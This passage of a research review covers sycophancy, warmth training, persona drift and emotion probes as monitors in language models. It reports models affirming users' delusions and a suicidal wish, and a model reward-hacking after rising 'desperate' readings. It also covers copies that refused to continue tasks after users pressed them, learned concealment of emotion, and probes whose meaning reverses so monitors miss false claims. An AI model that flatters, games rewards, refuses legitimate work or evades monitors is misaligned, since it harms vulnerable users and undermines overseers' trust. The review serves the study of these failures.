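*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong that has not been peer reviewed, tests whether a wish for approval explains the effect of positive emotions. Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B were given 100 prompts, including delusions, bad business ideas and pseudoscience. Another model judged whether each reply validated the claim and whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh. Steering towards the average of the "happy", "loving" and "proud" vectors made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Subtracting that average made Qwen somewhat harsher but never made Gemma harsh, so the trade-off between sycophancy and harshness in Claude may not occur in all models.

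Steering towards a "compliance" direction, built from stories about approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing, raised the sycophancy rate from about 20 to 80 percent in Qwen and from about 17 to 62 percent in Gemma. But this direction overlapped strongly with positive valence, so the researchers projected the positive-emotion direction out of it.

Steering with the compliance direction no longer made the models more sycophantic once positive emotion was removed from it, although their tone stayed warm. The positive-emotion direction still increased sycophancy after compliance was removed from it.

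It is safer to conclude that the remainder no longer increased sycophancy than that it lowered it, as the post says, because Qwen's final rate was about 18 percent, compared with about 20 percent without steering. A warm tone alone was therefore not enough to make these models agree with false claims. The post doesn't compare these directions with random ones, and what distinguishes the positive-emotion direction from a merely warm tone is still unidentified.

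### Ready-made personas and general disagreement

Developers can also reduce sycophancy without emotion vectors. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compares role vectors from a public library with a vector built specifically for sycophancy. Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role, such as Skeptic, and when it acts as its usual assistant. The sycophancy vector is computed from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

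The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Kelkar and colleagues measured

$$\log p(\text{the user's answer}) - \log p(\text{the other answer}),$$

which is positive when the model favours the user's view. On average, steering towards Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge lowered this score by 68 percent as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and by 98 percent as much in Qwen 3 32B. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, so they were not the same direction under another name.

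The result for Gemma is more convincing than the one for Qwen, although its 68 percent sounds less impressive. Random vectors of the same size lowered Gemma's score by only 0.15 on average, and all three role vectors lowered it by clearly more. In Qwen, random vectors lowered the score by 0.76 on average, roughly halving the odds that the model picks the user's answer. The effects of the role vectors and the purpose-built vector were all less than two standard deviations beyond that average, so part of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

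If agreeable characters caused sycophancy, steering towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator should have increased it, but in Gemma the effects were tiny and inconsistent. Qwen isn't a fair test, because it already sided with the user 84 percent of the time and two of the three vectors steered away from their roles. Kelkar and colleagues did not measure warmth, so a Skeptic vector might still produce replies like the blunt one about the paintings.

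A vector that reduces agreement might also make a model reject true statements. Kelkar and colleagues checked this in Qwen with eight true and eight false claims. An AI grader found the correct fact in all 16 replies with the Skeptic vector and all 16 with the Judge vector, but three replies with the Devil's Advocate vector were unclear.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran a larger version of this check on Llama-3-8B. Users asserted both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just going along with the user. Llama agreed with "books are better than movies" 90 percent of the time but usually rejected the reverse, so its high agreement rate does not by itself indicate sycophancy.

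Buchan then steered Llama along the difference between its average activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. Sycophantic agreement, on the topics where Llama had accepted both sides, fell by 89 percent. Agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14 or 20 percent, depending on how Buchan grouped the results. Llama's activations distinguished the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction had an equal component along both.

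Results on philosophical opinions may not carry over to delusions, so a developer who tested the Skeptic vector only on philosophy would not know whether it helps the user with the paintings. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared vectors for agreeing with false facts and for agreeing with opinions. Their cosine similarity was 0.84 in a Gemma model but −0.11 in a Llama model. In Llama, the rate of agreement with opinions varied by 59 points under steering with the opinion vector, but by only 19 points with the false-fact vector.

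### Training a model to be warm

Most developers change a model's tone by training it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations in a warmer tone, telling it to preserve their content and accuracy. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

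On plain questions, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap depended on what the user added:

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

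Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference to the gap. Overall, warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees.

The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The abstract reports that error rates rise by 10 to 30 points. That is more than the average rise for plain questions and presumably reflects the worst combinations of model, task and context.

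Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Depending on the condition, these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

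Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, with either the original replies or warm rewrites. If warmth caused the damage, training on the original replies should have done less harm than training on the rewrites. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

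| Model | Misconceptions: before | Original replies | Warm replies | General knowledge: before | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 65 | 65 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 73 | 76 | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 73 | 70 | 71 | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Accuracy fell in every case, and the warm replies were not consistently worse. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions. This is a serious objection to attributing the whole drop in accuracy to warmth, at least in small models, but it doesn't explain why cold training left Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models mostly unharmed.

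Ibrahim and colleagues compared two sets of rewritten replies, but Shi and colleagues used the original replies as the control for their warm rewrites. Their rewriting may therefore have changed the quality of the text as well as its tone.

Their sycophancy test provides little evidence about whether warmth makes models more sycophantic. Before any fine-tuning, Llama resisted the user's view on only 3.7 percent of the questions, which left almost no room for it to get worse. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions in another experiment, resistance rose slightly, for example from 5.5 to 8.6 percent in a warm Llama model. This seems to contradict the *Nature* result for sad users, but the models were choosing between fixed answers, so they had little opportunity to console anyone by agreeing with them.

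Shi and colleagues' own data also contain some evidence that training for warmth makes models less honest, even when the training examples resemble the test tasks. They trained the models on 4,803 such examples, with replies that were either warm throughout or suited to the task, such as firm replies to users seeking agreement. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the warm version scored lower than both the original model and the task-suited version in all three model families. In Llama, the warm version scored 27 percent, the original model 50 percent and the task-suited version 42 percent.

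### Cause or companion

People who rate chatbots also associate warmth with sycophancy, though only moderately. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy correlated with its perceived empathy (0.32) and agreeableness (0.47). Uncritical agreement correlated with perceived empathy but obsequiousness did not, which suggests that users can tell fawning from understanding.

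The steering experiments are good evidence that adding "loving" or similar vectors can cause sycophancy, but they don't establish that warmth itself is responsible. A vector averaged from loving stories may also encode a tendency not to contradict people, since people often soften or withhold hard truths to protect a relationship. Warm training data could teach the same tendency. Claude's unsteered reply about the paintings and the warm but no more sycophantic replies in *The Geometry of Yes* both suggest that a model can be warm without being sycophantic. Most likely, models learn warmth and agreement together, and developers can separate them with the right data.

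Separating them experimentally requires varying tone and agreement independently. One model would write four replies to every message in a training set, so that the quality of the writing stays the same. For the message about the paintings, they might begin like this:

| | Rejects the false belief | Accepts the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "That sounds frightening. I don't think your paintings predicted the flood." | "That sounds frightening. You have a rare gift." |
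| **Neutral** | "Your paintings did not predict the flood." | "Your paintings predicted the flood." |

Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on each set and test all four on kinds of false belief that were absent from training. If the copy trained on warm corrections accepted more false beliefs than the one trained on neutral corrections, warmth itself would be contributing. If it didn't, the warm data in earlier studies probably contained agreement as well as a warm tone. Following Buchan, the test should include users who state the truth, for instance that the paintings are probably coincidences, so that a model can't succeed by contradicting everyone.

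The same replies would yield vectors that separate warmth from agreement more cleanly. Subtracting the activations for neutral corrections from those for warm corrections gives a direction for warmth with the stance held fixed, and subtracting those for corrections from those for acceptances in the same tone gives a direction for agreement. Researchers could then apply the matching test proposed earlier for "desperate" to cases where a model corrects a neutral user but gives in to a sad one. If lowering the warmth component to its level for the neutral user made the model correct the sad user too, warmth would be part of the reason it had given in.

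## Emotional conversations, crises and the use of probes as monitors

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one message or a short staged scenario. Late in a long conversation, a model also responds to its own earlier replies. It may have drifted from its usual character, and a direction found on short prompts may no longer represent the same thing.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

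Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the first of these changes in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They also recorded its activations when it answered as itself. The *Assistant Axis* is the average activation of the model as itself minus the average over the roles:

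$$a = \mu_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mu_r.$$

A high reading means the model is close to its usual persona, which isn't necessarily cold. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to base models that were describing their own jobs, the models mentioned therapists and consultants more often.

The researchers then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The readings stayed in the normal range when the topic was coding or writing, but fell much lower when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI is conscious. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

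The model may be reacting to each message largely afresh, while the messages themselves become more intense. The data fit this explanation at least as well as the gradual slide suggested by the word "drift". The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. In one conversation that began with a request to play a criminal, ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen back to its usual persona.

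Harmful replies are more likely after a low reading, but a low reading doesn't show that a particular reply will be harmful. Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied (r = 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant end, and the model complied more often when playing the demon.

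### Putting a floor under the axis

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues used a method they call *activation capping*. Unlike ordinary steering, it acts only when the reading falls below a threshold $\tau$. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h^\top v - \tau,\; 0).$$

Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 3$. An activation of $(5, 4)$ has a reading of 5, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. An activation of $(1, 4)$ has a reading of 1, so the minimum is −2 and the rule moves the activation to $(3, 4)$. The second number, which stands for everything else the model represents, stays the same.

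To set this up, the researchers first measured the axis at every layer. They then collected readings from 912,000 responses and tried several percentiles of these readings as the floor, settling on the 25th. Finally, they tried different groups of layers, because capping a single layer had little effect. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, with the floor active at every token.

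Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to extract harmful answers. It cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 percent. Without any intervention, 65 to 89 percent of these prompts succeeded, so a quarter to a third or more would still succeed with capping. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. They seem to have chosen the settings using these same tests, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new ones.

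These tests could miss two drawbacks of the floor. The 25th percentile is close to the assistant's average reading, so the floor probably alters many ordinary replies as well as unusual ones. Requests to write in a particular voice also move the model away from its persona, so the floor could interfere with creative writing, which none of the four tests covers.

The evidence on emotionally vulnerable users consists of individual conversations. In one, a simulated user tells Qwen about a trauma they are afraid to mention to anyone else. As the user withdraws from other people, Qwen promises to be with them forever and misses a possible allusion to suicide. In another, a user who has grown attached to Llama says they want to leave the world behind, and Llama endorses the wish. In a third, a user comes to believe they are discovering a new kind of mind. Their family is worried, but Qwen assures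 them that they are "not losing touch with reality".

Lu and colleagues replayed these conversations with capping. Both models still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. Llama recognized the signs of serious distress, and Qwen became more measured about AI consciousness. This suggests that the persona contributed to the harmful replies. But the user's messages were fixed in advance, so we can't tell from the replays how a person would have responded to the better replies, or whether the conversation would have reached the same point. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies are the best way to handle such situations.

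### Representations that reverse

Capping assumes that the axis keeps its meaning throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that some directions do not. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question $q$, they compared the probe's score $\phi$ for the true answer $a^+$ with its score for the false answer $a^-$:

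$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \left[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\right].$$

A positive margin means the probe tends to score the true answers higher, and a negative one means it has them backwards.

A simple probe failed once a user declared it "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. It may have been detecting which answer was expected rather than which was true. The researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the probe had to find something that stayed constant when the expected answer changed.

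They then gave the model long conversations before the questions. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts only fell from 99 to 95 percent.

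The model seems to be adapting to a role. When a script had two chatbots argue over whether they were conscious, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had apparently made the claims itself. After one further exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the readings on chakras moved part of the way back towards the truth.

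The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made the model more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, however, it made "yes" more likely, as it had with an empty prompt. A developer who tests an intervention on one long conversation therefore can't assume it will have the same effect in another.

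This is a particular problem for a chatbot talking to someone with a delusion. A monitor might interrupt whenever the model asserts something that it represents as false. If the conversation has reversed that representation, the monitor will miss the false claim. The study covers only factuality and ethics in a small number of conversations, so it doesn't show whether emotion vectors also reverse. Researchers could test this by placing the eviction message after different long conversations and repeating the readings and the steering.

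### How researchers judge replies to people in crisis

Researchers need a standard for a good reply to know whether an internal representation helps someone in crisis. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) developed one with psychologists, practitioners and people who had experienced mental health problems. They defined six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviour.

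Some of these categories depend on intention. In this scheme, self-harm means deliberate injury without any wish to die, often to relieve emotional pain. Two people could describe the same injury and belong in different categories, so a probe that detects only the topic could not tell the two cases apart.

The researchers selected 206 messages to check their method and 2,046 for the main test, from about 239,000 messages in 12 public datasets. Four experts and three language models labelled the 206 messages. GPT-4o-mini agreed most closely with the experts, so it labelled the rest. Five models then replied to each of the 2,046 messages three times, and a language model scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol the experts had designed. The researchers had compared this judge with experts on a separate set of replies.

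GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. Inappropriate or harmful replies were a particular problem in conversations about self-harm and suicidal ideation. All five models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, relied on stock phrases and often missed the user's context. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but the scheme can still be used to test them.

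The audit tests single messages, so it can't detect the kind of failure that Lu and colleagues found late in a conversation. It also relies on GPT-4o-mini to label the messages. If GPT-4o-mini missed an indirect sign of risk in a message, the results for that category would not include the message.

### Recognizing danger and acting on it

When a model replies poorly to an indirect message, it may not have recognized the danger, or it may have recognized it and replied as if it had not. These failures need different remedies, but the replies alone don't show which one occurred. The second is plausible, since models sometimes encode that a request is harmful and comply anyway.

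Neither Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues test this. The first study measures only replies, and the Assistant Axis represents the model's persona rather than the user's risk. To make the causal link, researchers would have to find a representation of suicidal intent and show that changing it changes the reply. They could begin with pairs of messages like these:

- "I've found a home for the dog and I won't need the flat after Friday. My new job in Lisbon starts on Monday."
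- "I've found a home for the dog and I won't need the flat after Friday. I've written to everyone I wanted to write to."

Both people are making arrangements, and neither mentions death or sadness. Clinicians would first rate how worrying each message is, without seeing the other message. The researchers would then train a probe on open disclosures of suicidal thoughts and test it on these indirect ones. They would compare it with a baseline that uses only averaged word vectors. They would also include sad messages from people who are not at risk, to check that the probe detects more than sadness.

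The researchers would then apply the matching test proposed earlier for "desperate", lowering the risk component of the more worrying message to its level in the less worrying one. If the model uses the representation, it should become less likely to ask whether the person is safe. Where the model missed a danger that clinicians saw, the researchers would raise the component. If the reply improved, the model was already able to respond well, but its representation of the risk had been too weak.

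Clinicians would rate all the replies without knowing which came from an altered model. The experiment can use messages written for it or collected earlier, so nobody in crisis would receive a reply the researchers had deliberately made worse. A second round would place the worrying sentence 20 turns before the user's last message, because the model may recognize the danger at first but fail to retrieve that information later.

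### What would set off an alarm

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion probes as monitors while a model is running. If the "desperate" or "angry" probe became strongly active, the system could check the output more closely, pass the conversation to a person or intervene to calm the model's internal state. The proposal is mainly meant to prevent the model from misbehaving. Detecting a distressed user would require a probe for the user's emotion rather than the reply's.

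Their own examples show why a high reading is hard to interpret. Most of the strongest readings they found in transcripts from Claude's training came from role-play that the task called for or from emotional material that the model was reading. "Panicked" was active when Claude found 21 customers in a document that listed 20. "Angry" was active when Claude refused to help design features that would exploit children, so an alarm for anger could interrupt a refusal that the developers want.

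Acute crises are also rare in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a problem even for a good probe. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves an acute crisis, and the alarm goes off in 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the others. The share of alarms that are genuine is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.08,$$

or about one in twelve. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more of the real crises.

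The right threshold depends on what the system does once a probe's reading crosses it. Having a second model check a draft reply takes little compute, so a low threshold is acceptable. Human review exposes a private conversation to a stranger, so it should require stronger evidence. Steering is riskier still, because it changes the reply the user receives. Steering towards "calm" made Claude more likely to flatter users, so doing it automatically in response to distress could make the model agree with a frightened person's false beliefs.

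No threshold is likely to suit every model and setting, because the strength of a reading depends on the stories used to build the vector, the layer, the baseline and the text that comes before the message. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had higher readings for joy and tranquillity and lower ones for sadness and fear when a question began with one sentence introducing the speaker as a member of Anthropic's model welfare team. This may be because the model was preparing a more composed answer.

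Developers could reduce these problems by comparing each reading with earlier ones in the same conversation and by combining readings over several turns. Combining readings would help when a user mentions despair and then asks for a recipe.

### Readings that move without the behaviour

Another difficulty is that emotion readings can change as expected while the model's behaviour stays the same. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) tested the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 50 tasks that required a tool which always failed. Once the model had tried at least five times and its output had become more erratic, they inserted a message. The message either offered technical advice or told the model that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop. Each kind had a personal and an impersonal version.

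| Inserted message | "Hopeful" | "Resigned" | "Calm" | Tasks abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, impersonal | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 8 |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 14 |
| Reassuring, personal | 0.41 | 1.20 | 0.58 | 36 |

Giving up is the sensible choice when a tool is permanently broken. The two reassuring messages produced similar readings for these three emotions, but the model gave up far more often after the personal one. A monitor based on the readings would have treated the two cases as nearly the same. The words alone don't explain the difference, because shuffling the words of the personal message left the rate of giving up at 8 percent.

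The probes had classified short stories with 99.3 percent accuracy, but Santana and Vico only assume that the probes still measure the same emotions when the model is using a tool. If they don't, the mismatch between the probes' readings and the model's behaviour may be a fault in the probes. Either way, a monitor's developers have to validate it on the behaviour they want to prevent, in the setting where they will use it.

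### Emotion probes in a system card

Developers publish *system cards* that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) uses emotion probes to study how the model represents its own situation. Researchers asked the model 450 questions about topics such as being shut down or lacking memory, and took probe readings just before each reply. They used plain factual questions as the zero point and messages from mildly distressed users for comparison.

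Earlier models had similar readings for distressed users and for questions about themselves, with more sadness and less joy than for factual questions. Mythos Preview's sadness reading was clearly higher for distressed users than for questions about itself. Rephrasing 90 of the questions more positively lowered its sadness reading from 0.014 to 0.007. That drop is small compared with the difference from user distress, for which the card reports 0.043.

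The card also compares the probes with language models that judged the emotion expressed in the replies. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence, so neither measure can replace the other. When the probes registered negative emotion and the judges did not, the model was usually describing an emotion without expressing it, for example by writing about "something that functions like resistance". A few sparse autoencoder features related to faking and hiding emotions were also active, but they appeared where the text discussed performing contentment. Anthropic finds no clear sign that they indicate anything beyond the subject of the text.

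Anthropic monitored the model in use with language models that read the transcripts, not with emotion probes. These monitors found negative emotion in 1 to 2 percent of cases, almost always when the model was failing at a task, and often while the user criticized it. But they missed a problem that several users reported, where some copies of the model declared a task too difficult and refused to continue, even after repeated exchanges with the user. A probe might have caught these cases, but the card doesn't report testing this.

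One use of probes comes closer to monitoring. Santana and Vico report that the card describes a "desperate" vector rising over hundreds of failed tool calls, followed by reward hacking. An alarm might be useful in such a case, because the reading rises before the behaviour developers want to prevent.

### Training away distress

Developers could also try to prevent a model from expressing distress. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied models that sometimes express frustration and despair when replying to difficult tasks. To compare base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, they had another model mark where emotional language first appeared in a reply, then had each version continue from the same starting points. Post-training made the distress worse in Gemma, and the researchers proposed further fine-tuning to reduce it.

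The argument for doing so is that a chatbot serves a panicking user poorly if it starts to express despair, and that more training may be able to correct the problem if post-training amplified it.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model trained to stop expressing an emotion might keep the underlying representation and learn to conceal it, and that this habit could spread to other forms of secrecy or dishonesty. They also warn that if the training did remove the representation, the model might no longer respond properly to situations that should cause concern. They would rather train models to push back honestly and warmly, and to mention emotional considerations in their reasoning where appropriate.

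The first warning is a prediction that they did not test by training a model. Claude's level tone when it cheated under "desperate" steering is not evidence of learned concealment. The concealment features in the Mythos Preview card also have an ordinary explanation.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a way to check whether training has removed a tendency or only hidden it. The study used 450 distressed replies to puzzles to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. Training only 15 to 25 percent of the adapter's weights made Gemma's replies as distressed as training all of them did. For Qwen and OLMo, 25 percent was not enough. Gemma apparently needs less new learning because the tendency is already there.

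Researchers could run this procedure on Gemma before and after the fine-tuning that Soligo and colleagues propose. If the calmer model returned to distress just as easily, the training would have changed mainly the model's output. They would also need to measure the emotion vectors during difficult tasks, the rate of cheating, and honesty on unrelated questions. They could reasonably interpret the results as concealment only if the text became calm, the "desperate" readings stayed high, and the model also became less honest on the unrelated questions. Fine-tuning a second copy on unemotional text of the same length would show how much of any change comes from fine-tuning in general.

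This test works only if the developers have not trained the model to lower the readings. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, warns that a company that relies on self-reports and internal emotion readings may end up optimizing both. A model could then learn to represent desperation in a way that the old probe doesn't detect, and the monitor would indicate calm in the cases it was built to catch. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest the less direct approach of including more examples of people and AI characters handling adversity well in the pretraining text. This approach doesn't train the model to produce particular expressions or readings, but it is expensive to test because each comparison requires pretraining another model.
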